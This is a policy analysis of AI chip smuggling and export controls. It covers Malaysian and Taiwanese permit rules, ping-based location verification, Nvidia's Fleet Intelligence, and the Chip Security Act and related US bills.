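On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting US-origin high-performance AI chips needs a Malaysian permit. The ministry relied on the catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods not on the country's control list. A trader who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

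Malaysia's permit requirement applies when chips leave the country or pass through it. It does not restrict sales to another company inside Malaysia, or stop data centres renting computing power to Chinese customers. A smuggler who labels servers as ordinary computers will not apply for a permit, but customs officers who open the box now have a Malaysian offence to enforce. Before July 2025, they might have found Nvidia chips on the way to China and had no clear ground for stopping them.

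It is unclear whether Malaysia has refused a permit or prosecuted anyone under the rule. The main alleged shipments through Malaysia in the American and Singaporean cases took place before July 2025, so they cannot show whether the permit works. Comparing Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade provides a rough test, because an effective permit should have narrowed the gap between them after July 2025. A narrower gap would not necessarily mean fewer chips in China, however, because smugglers could have moved to other countries.

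Taiwan restricts these exports under its own Foreign Trade Act, which requires a permit for strategic high-tech goods. Sending them to mainland China without a permit is punishable by up to five years in prison. In June 2025 Taiwan also added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Its prosecutors can therefore treat diversion as an offence against Taiwan's own security, as they did in the B300 case.

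### Interests and objections

Taiwan has an obvious reason to keep AI chips from the Chinese military, which threatens it. Singapore and Malaysia face no such threat and trade heavily with both the United States and China. Malaysia has long said that it recognises only United Nations Security Council sanctions. If either country enforced American export controls as such, it would find it harder to refuse a request from Beijing to enforce China's own controls, such as those on rare earths.

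Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November, "We do not enforce America's export controls". He added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to evade them. He also objected that Singapore lacks full information about where the chips end up. Many of the goods on Singaporean invoices never enter the country, so customs officers there cannot inspect them.

Both countries still want American chips for themselves, so they have a reason to help. A Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that access to leading technology was in the national interest. American lawmakers had just called for strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. The November 2026 rule then imposed licensing requirements on both countries. In response, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government was talking to Washington and to businesses,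 and would not condone firms that use Singapore to break foreign laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

The licence approvals give transit countries another objection. Malaysia might reasonably ask why it should prosecute a trader for sending H200s to a Chinese company when Washington has approved hundreds of thousands of AI chips for sale there, and Trump made H200 sales conditional on a 25% cut for the US government. The American answer is that licensing, unlike smuggling, lets officials choose the buyer and set conditions. That answer is persuasive only if officials examine the buyers closely, and the House committee's critics doubt that they do.

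Wong said Singapore and the United States are working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement". Neither government has published details. More American inspectors would help with visits, but they would still need Singapore's police to compel a witness or seize a company's records.

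## Checking where chips are after sale

An exporter learns little about a server after the sale unless it checks. Warranty claims and support calls provide some information, but a buyer who has sent servers to China has good reason to avoid both. The exporter can ask the customer for a signed statement, inspect the machines by video or in person, or time the chips' replies to a signal sent over the internet. What anyone can fairly expect of exporters after a sale depends on how well these methods work and what they cost.

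### Statements, cameras and visits

A signed statement that the servers are still in place is easy to produce, and a smuggler will sign one as readily as an honest customer. A false statement may still help prosecutors, as end-user declarations have in Singapore's fraud case. A video tour is a little better because the exporter can ask to see particular serial numbers on the spot, but the customer holds the camera, and the exporter can't be sure which building the video shows.

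A visitor can switch a server on and read its chips' serial numbers electronically, which would have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case. The visitor can test a random sample instead of every machine. If half of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, the chance that ten chosen at random all work is about one in a thousand. If only a tenth are dummies, the visitor has to test 44 to cut the chance of finding none to 1%.

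Visits are expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an even costlier past practice, in which employees followed chips from the factory to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

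Unlike BIS, an exporter can write a right to visit at short notice into the sales contract, and refuse further orders if the customer turns its staff away. Such visits are realistic for a server maker with a $60 million order, but not for a small reseller that would have to send someone to Malaysia to inspect one server.

### How a timed signal works

Delay-based (or ping-based) location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a signal to work out the farthest it could be from the sender. The sender is a server at a known location, called a landmark. The chip signs its answer with its own secret cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to forge one.

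1. The landmark server generates a new random number, the challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and uses the public key to check that the right chip signed the right number. Nobody can play back an old reply, because the number is new each time.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

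Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds (5 each way) is at most 1,000 km away. Even Hainan, the large island at the southern end of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland.

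| Round trip to Singapore | Maximum distance | Places the reply rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | Jakarta, Bangkok, Hainan and mainland China |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Bangkok, Hainan and mainland China |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | Shenzhen and Shanghai, but not quite Hainan |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Shanghai, but not Shenzhen |

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from Singapore, could in theory reply to a server there in 3.1 milliseconds. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, it shows only that the chip is within 800 km. Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. A chip in Shenzhen cannot reply to Singapore over fibre in less than about 26 milliseconds, however good the connection.

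A smuggler could deliberately delay the replies, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that this would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, and give regulators a reason to look closer. Speeding replies up is much harder. Even at the speed of radio signals through air, nearly 300 km per millisecond, a 10-millisecond reply must come from within 1,500 km, which is still short of Hainan.

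*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that dark fibre, private cable that avoids the congestion of the public internet, could help someone fake a chip's location. Signals in dark fibre still cannot travel faster than light in glass, so it helps only if the system's operator has allowed for typical network delays to get a more precise location. A system that relies on the physical limit alone is harder to fool but locates chips less precisely.

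A rough estimate of a chip's location is good enough in Singapore but much less useful close to China. Taiwan is about 130 km from the mainland at the narrowest point of the strait, and a signal takes only 1.3 milliseconds to travel that distance and back. To prove that a chip is still in Taiwan, the operator would need a landmark close to the data centre and a very quick reply. The same is true of northern Vietnam, which borders China.

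Satellite positioning (GPS) would be far more precise, to within about three metres in good conditions. But satellite signals often don't penetrate data centre walls, and IAPS notes that an attacker can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

### The CSET study

The most thorough assessment of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The study judges each method by four criteria: verifiability (others can confirm the result), accuracy (it locates the chip closely enough), security (it resists cheating) and repeatability (it can be used again later).

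The researchers compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of electronic positioning. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some on verifiability or accuracy as well, Feldgoise explained in an interview, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not find more per dollar in any scenario. This result depends on the range of assumptions in the simulation, but it makes sense because each extra signal costs almost nothing once the landmarks are running, while each extra inspection costs about as much as the first.

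CSET still wants inspections to investigate what the signals reveal. A missing reply doesn't show whether the chip is in China or just in storage, so someone has to check in person.

CSET also wants a central system, in which one body knows where each chip should be and checks that it is there, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each owner had to report its own missing chips instead, the system would depend on smugglers reporting themselves. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for instance, would lose sales if its own system caught a large customer smuggling chips.

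CSET suggests that companies first choose their own methods while the industry tests them, and that BIS then decide which to require, if any. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS should accept only methods that meet all four criteria, and only two currently do.

The study is more cautious than many supporters of chip tracking. It concludes that location checks would help BIS by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that "significant shortcomings" limit the checks' net value and have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes two of these shortcomings, citing Tech Times. Timed signals are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and they cannot show who is using a chip.

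Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city with many data centres, is less than 20 miles (about 32 km) from parts of Singapore, so a location signal might not reveal that a server had crossed the border. It also would not detect a handover to an unauthorised company in the next building. Feldgoise said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### Why the cost estimates differ

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software scheme for location verification would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In 2026 CSET called the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The two descriptions are compatible because they cover different amounts of work.

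IAPS had in mind a software change to chips that already contain the necessary hardware. It also distinguished locating any chip anywhere from confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country, which is easier and needs far fewer landmarks. A handful in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok would cover several of the main transit points in the criminal cases.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives another IAPS estimate, that placing landmarks near the world's major data centres would take 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At that price, $1 million pays for eight servers for five years, with nothing left for the software. The operator could spend less by renting existing machines, as researchers did when they used Google's cloud servers to demonstrate the method on H100s.

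Besides sending signals, CSET's preferred system requires somebody to record where every chip belongs, update the record after each resale, oversee the operator and send inspectors to check suspicious cases. Much of this takes staff time, which grows with the number of chips and alarms. The IAPS figure is therefore credible for a small signalling scheme but far too low for a full enforcement programme.

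Signals remain cheap compared with the goods. Even $12.5 million a year, spread over a million chips, is $12.50 a chip, while the servers in the Supermicro case cost about $31,000 a chip. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a large exporter to refuse the signals, but a better reason to object to the inspections and record-keeping, particularly for small firms.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has location software called Fleet Intelligence. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reported in December that it would be an optional update, starting with the Blackwell generation, and would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software combines those delays with telemetry,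 the routine data that servers send about themselves.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes a free, open-source service that shows operators where their chips are around the world, monitors the machines' health and uses cryptography to check that the chips are genuine and unaltered. A data-centre manager might well want it for reasons unrelated to export controls.

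Nvidia has since moved towards requiring its Fleet Intelligence software. Early in November 2026, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that cloud companies in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement gave no starting date or list of chip models, and did not explain what would happen to operators that declined.

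The announced requirement would have covered Megaspeed, which rented out chips. It would probably not have covered Flying Tiger, the Taiwanese server trader that declared itself the end user of 130 machines. A smuggler could avoid the requirement by posing as a manufacturer or a university that wants servers for its own use, unless Nvidia extends it to such buyers.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers only a small fraction of the chips the company has sold. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000, according to Bloomberg's figures. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one recent quarter would buy more than a million chips even at $100,000 each, which is more than three times the price in the Supermicro case.

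Huang conceded to the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. Fleet Intelligence can give an honest operator good evidence to show BIS in an audit. It is much less likely to reveal a chip in Shenzhen, because the buyer of a smuggled server can choose not to install the software. A diverted chip would usually stop reporting or never start, and Nvidia would notice only if it knew which chips should be reporting.

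Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also relies on signed self-reports that, according to Voltgrid News' summary of the Tech Times article, work only on Blackwell chips and their successors, the Vera Rubin generation. This would exclude the H100s and H200s involved in several of the American prosecutions. Researchers have demonstrated timed signals on H100s, so the limitation may be in Fleet Intelligence rather than in the chips.

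### Silent chips, false alarms and stolen keys

A chip with no outside connection cannot respond to a signal, and some chips are offline for legitimate reasons. Government agencies and banks isolate some computers from the internet for security. Other chips are in storage, under repair or waiting for a data centre to get power. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports compulsory location checks, proposes periodic in-person audits of offline sites. Smugglers would also have a reason to claim that their sites were offline, so an exporter would have to inspect customers who say they are offline more often than others.

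A server's failure to answer a signal can still be informative. If Supermicro had required the servers it sold to Company-1 to answer one within two months of delivery, replicas could not have done it. Company-1 could have said that the machines were in storage, as the auditors were later led to believe, but the lack of an answer would have given Supermicro reason to ask where the servers were before anyone travelled to inspect them.

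False alarms come mainly from congested networks. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 30 milliseconds to answer a signal from Singapore, it could, based on the delay alone, be in Shenzhen. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* points out that congestion changes with traffic, so a fixed allowance will not correct for it. The simplest remedy is to send many signals and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only add to the delay.

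Some false alarms would remain. If a system covered a million chips and wrongly flagged 1% of them, there would be 10,000 false alarms to explain, far more than the number of end-use checks BIS completes in a year. Explaining them might take far fewer than 10,000 visits, because chips in one building usually share a connection and would be flagged together. If all 10,000 were in five data centres, inspectors would need to make only five visits.

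The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted it, a computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel take the threat more seriously and propose identifying each chip by physical quirks in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

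How much this matters depends on who is cheating. IAPS thinks that faking locations at scale would be impractical for most parties other than states, if regulators also keep a register of chips. A broker with 200 chips is unlikely to have the equipment to extract their keys, but a buyer backed by the Chinese government, as alleged in the Earthmade case, might have it.

### Knowing where each chip belongs

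A timed signal shows roughly where a chip is, but this is of limited use unless somebody has recorded where the chip should be. No public body keeps such a record for AI chips. The register that IAPS describes would list each chip's serial number, the company that bought it and where it is supposed to run. Mobile phone networks similarly check a handset's identity number against a list of stolen phones and block any that are listed.

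A register would have settled much of the argument about Megaspeed's missing chips, because it would have shown whether the customs total counted any chips twice and who owns any that Megaspeed sold. Nvidia and its resellers have some of this information in their sales and warranty files, but no single company has all of it.

The register would quickly go out of date unless owners had a duty to report resales, and a dishonest owner could report a false resale. Timed signals would provide a check on the register, but they have to be compared with its entries, so neither is much use without the other.

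Even a perfect system for locating chips cannot recover them, because American officials have no way to collect a server once it is in Shenzhen. IAPS discusses chips that stop working or slow down outside their permitted region, but AI Frontiers cautions that making such a feature secure may need more extensive changes to the hardware. Without such a feature, an alert can still help an exporter refuse the next order and withhold repairs, and can give investigators a lead. In the Supermicro case, one buyer allegedly kept ordering for two years, so an early alert might have prevented the diversion of far more chips than the ones it concerned.

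### Objections from industry and customers

The chip industry has argued that the technology is not ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports legislation requiring location checks, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

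Nvidia's use of Fleet Intelligence on 100,000 chips makes it hard to call location checks infeasible, at least for its newer chips. It is fairer to call them untested, because most of those 100,000 chips belong to customers who chose to install the software, and a willing customer's chips are much easier to locate than a smuggler's.

Critics concerned about privacy compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American proposal that would have given the government a way into encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a timed signal would not reveal what a customer was doing with a chip, or even exactly where it was. That is a good answer about the signal, but the register is more sensitive. It would list every large buyer's chips and their locations, which would interest competitors and foreign spies, so its operator would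 have to protect it accordingly.

Others fear that location checks would bring backdoors or a "kill switch", a way to disable a chip remotely. Location checks that use timed signals require neither. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* asserts that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill does not require them. Any software that answers messages from the internet also gives attackers a place to look for flaws. Nvidia has published Fleet Intelligence as open source, so customers can at least look for flaws themselves.

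Foreign customers may object even if the system works well. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives in July 2025 over American plans to track chips and other alleged security risks in the H20. Industry groups worry that buyers elsewhere will become suspicious too and turn to Huawei. Transformer notes that Huawei's chips are still well behind, so a customer who switched over a timed signal would lose a lot of performance.

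Honest customers could also gain from the checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that owners could use location reports to prove that they have not diverted their chips, which would make compliance easier. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American licence rules risked "vilifying an entire region", but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. A buyer in Malaysia who now has to wait for a licence may find a location check less of a nuisance than the wait, provided that BIS counts the check in the buyer's favour.

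The hardest objection to answer is that a chip's location reveals too little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A timed signal would give the same result in both cases. To find out which it is, an exporter has to ask the data centre about its tenants, and the November 2026 rule on remote access gives exporters a legal reason to ask.

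## Bills before the US Congress

Nvidia can decide which customers must install Fleet Intelligence and can later reverse that decision, but the Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking after sale for AI chips sent abroad. It is one of three export-control bills that congressional leaders plan to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking machines. None of the three was law on 7 December 2026, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to act.

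### Three versions of the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the House version with Bill Foster, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that endorses the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In June Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

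The table compares these two texts with the original, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The March column is based on the clauses Rehman quotes.

| Clause | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | About four, including audits | Four, including audits |
| Limit on the requirement | Feasible techniques | "Maximum extent practicable" | Must fit Commerce's own recommendations |
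| Reports to BIS | Required from licence holders with credible information | Required when a check fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may require them |
| Stronger methods later | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate, within about three years | Optional, within about four years | Optional, within about four years |

Most of these changes give Commerce more time or more choice.

### Which chips, and which sales

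The June text covers the EAR categories for AI chips and the servers that contain them, along with close equivalents. It leaves out ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and anything not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards.

The duty applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip abroad. The text does not direct Commerce to apply it to chips inside the United States, which matters for schemes that begin with a domestic sale. Hao Global's American supplier would have had no duty under this act, and Hao Global itself would have been unlikely to volunteer for a location check. The gap would close only if chip designers put the software in every chip they sold, including those sold in the United States.

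The requirement would apparently not cover servers already in Malaysia until their owners transferred them to another country or user. Commerce could still check where they are, because the June text lets it verify the location of any exported chip that the bill covers.

### What counts as a security mechanism

Four kinds of check would satisfy the June text:

- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site
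- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary or another operator that Commerce considers reliable
- timed signals from a trusted landmark server
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern

A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that Commerce names.

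Commerce would choose the method, and it could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a signed statement from an American cloud company in Johor but require timed signals from a new local firm nearby. The American company's statement would count only if the company kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The draft doesn't make clear whether a foreign operator that Commerce considers reliable must meet the same conditions. This matters because a well-run front company would try hard to be considered reliable.

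The May 2025 bill required mechanisms that verify location and allowed no alternatives. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute from July 2025, already included audits and certifications. These help sites with no outside network connection, but they also allow Commerce to settle for the weakest of the listed options.

Rehman's main criticism is that "periodic" visits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, concedes that the word doesn't rule out random visits. Commerce could require them, and the text gives it a good reason to, because the mechanism must allow "reliable verification" and an audit that counts replicas as genuine is not reliable. But a company that preferred scheduled visits could point out that Congress could have written "unannounced" and did not.

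### Who has to act

The biggest uncertainty for an exporter is whether it would be responsible for complying. Under the June text, Commerce would have to require a mechanism on each chip, but the text does not specify which company must provide it. Commerce would have to seek public comment on which "categories of persons" the rule should cover. The text exempts chip foundries unless they also design the chips, so TSMC would not be responsible for Nvidia's chips.

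Nvidia is the obvious company to provide timed signals because it controls the software. Audits are harder to assign because the reseller who knows the buyer may be too small to carry them out. If Commerce made whoever ships the chip across a border responsible for the checks, small resellers would probably have to pay someone else to do them or leave the business.

### Deadlines

If the act became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by July 2027, propose a rule by September and issue a final rule by December. It would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and two more years to require them if it chose to.

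Rehman thinks these limits are far too long and assumes that industry pressure extended them. The order of events is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. Transformer reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies wrote to the committee in July 2025 to oppose the tracking requirements. By the end of August, Huizenga had a draft amendment to the previous year's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, with a one-year deadline.

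Industry lobbyists were not the only critics of the original 180-day deadline. Some critics argued that major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years. That is a weak objection to the current text, which does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks. Transformer cites an estimate that a software scheme could take as little as six months. A better argument for allowing a year is that Commerce has to hear from the companies, write the rule and decide who must follow it. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could finish early if it wanted to, but the text sets no penalty for finishing late.

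### Reporting suspected diversion

Under the May 2025 bill, a licence holder had to report promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. An exporter whose sale needed no licence might have had no duty to report.

Under the March 2026 version, by contrast, Commerce's final rule must require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, once there has been reasonable time to check or repair it. A seller would have to report even without proof of diversion, for example if a server in Kuala Lumpur stopped responding and nobody could explain why.

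However, the newer duty defines diversion more narrowly. If a Malaysian cloud company handed its servers to a Chinese-owned firm in the next building, the transfer might well need a licence, but nobody would have to report it under this clause because a timed signal would confirm that the chips were still in Malaysia. The 2025 bill covered diversion to the wrong user as well as to the wrong place. That older wording would now be more useful to BIS, because the November 2026 rule on remote access depends on who uses a data centre.

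Huizenga's June revision changed "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include" one, which would let Commerce drop the requirement. This discretion matters more than usual because current and former officials have accused senior people at Commerce of holding back chip investigations, though no court or inspector has tested those allegations.

### Kill switches, records and penalties

Nothing in the June text may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require a feature that could hinder a chip's performance, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or one that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. But the passage also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, so a foreign customer who fears a kill switch would need to know what those powers allow.

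Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user. This is the closest any of the three bills comes to a chip registry, and it is optional in all three versions of the act. In 2025 the act would have required information only from holders of licences and other authorisations, but the June text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, and there is a strong practical case for that, since timed signals are of little use without one.

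Breaking the act or its regulations would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act and carry that law's existing penalties, including a civil maximum of twice the value of the transaction. For a single server at the prices in the criminal cases, that is roughly $540,000. Depending on how Commerce wrote the rule, an exporter could presumably owe a penalty for shipping a server without an approved mechanism even if the server never left its authorised site.

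The June text would not change the EAR's definition of knowledge, but it would give exporters more information. Today a server maker may hear nothing after delivery. With a check in place, the company would learn in the normal course of business if an audit failed or a signal went unanswered. If it kept selling to the same buyer without asking why, it would find it hard to deny conscious disregard.

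Commerce could waive any of the requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks champions, would mostly bind the government. It would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences for these chips, so the ban would change little for exporters unless the administration had been about to relax that policy. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. With that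 power, lawmakers would have had a chance to object beforehand to the approvals of H200s and similar chips that became public in November 2026.

The bill also contains language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. BIS addressed much of this in its November rule. A statute would be harder for a later administration to withdraw, which might appeal to Congress after the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule.

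MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). The act concerns companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, whose machines Chinese foundries use to make chips. Partner countries would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that ASML get US permission. The act would not help find smuggled Nvidia servers, but it could make smuggled chips more valuable by limiting China's own production.

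### Bills outside the package

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. This approach suits chip smuggling well because the people who know most about it are often warehouse workers, sales staff and brokers. An anonymous tipster helped expose the Thai orders. The bill would not require exporters to do more checks, but if a seller ignored its employees' warnings, one of them would be more likely to report it to BIS.

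In June 2026, John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer announced a bill that would require American cloud companies to verify whether certain foreign entities are using US data centres to train AI models. The bill had no title or number at the end of that month, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). It would make the company renting out the chips responsible for this check, rather than the company that sold them.

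Foster plans a much stricter bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he intends to introduce it in the new year, and it would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. This might make a smuggled chip useless to its buyer, which no location check can do. But a chip that won't connect without permission is close to what foreign customers mean by a kill switch, and Foster took care in his current bill to reassure them on that point.

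None of these three proposals is among the measures that Faisal lists for the defence bill.

### Where the defence bill stands

Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, note that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the three chip measures. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support.

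Scott gave his approval shortly before the hearing at which Jensen Huang acknowledged smuggling. The final text was not yet out on 4 December, and Faisal, citing Bloomberg, expected it within days. Faisal describes the package's version of the Chip Security Act as offering a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, which resembles the 2026 versions and not the original. It is unclear from this description whether reporting would be compulsory.

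Both chambers must still pass the final bill and the president must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it a good place to attach measures the White House might otherwise resist. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that President Trump may have no choice but to bargain. But a measure included in an early draft can still be removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got the Gain AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. The act would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

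### Supporters and opponents

The package has support from both parties. Elizabeth Warren backs all three bills and told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The Chip Security Act would not quite require that, since an audit could replace a signal. Huizenga presents the act as supporting the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he acknowledged technical help from the administration and feedback from industry.

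Banks also claims public support, saying that over 60% of Americans oppose sending the highest-end chips to China. The survey he cited found that 57% favoured strictly limiting such sales and 36% were against. A larger share, 64%, favoured putting military advantage ahead of sales in chip policy generally, but neither question was about tracking chips.

Beijing denounced the chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). In the United States, the main opposition has come from trade associations. In their 2025 letter, they called for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected again in March 2026, saying the mandates were untested and possibly infeasible. CAIS Action Fund replies that the associations want the technology proved at global scale before anyone has to deploy it, which could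 postpone a mandate indefinitely.

Nobody has shown that timed signals work against large numbers of uncooperative buyers. A trial in one region would be a sensible way to find out, and the June text allows for one by letting Commerce vary the requirements by place. But the bill also accepts audits, which Supermicro and Nvidia have already carried out, so "infeasible" is a poor description of it.

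Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately called the measures feasible. This also weakens the objection, though Foster, as a sponsor, has an interest in the answer. He did not ask Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't adopting the tools voluntarily. CAIS Action Fund quotes a milder statement by Nvidia that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", which leaves room for doubt about cost and security.

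*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, criticizes the 2025 bill on security grounds. The bill already told Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new flaws, and Huizenga's June text keeps that requirement. Neither version requires a comparable study of the first set of mechanisms, although the June text would require Commerce to consult security experts, among others.

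A mandate would by law create customers for companies that sell location software or run landmark servers, so their claims that the technology is ready deserve as much caution as a chip maker's claims that it is not. Nvidia, though a chip maker, could also benefit from a mandate, since Commerce might accept Fleet Intelligence as a mechanism and so strengthen Nvidia's hold on its customers. Independent tests on chips whose owners are trying to cheat would be more persuasive than either side's claims.

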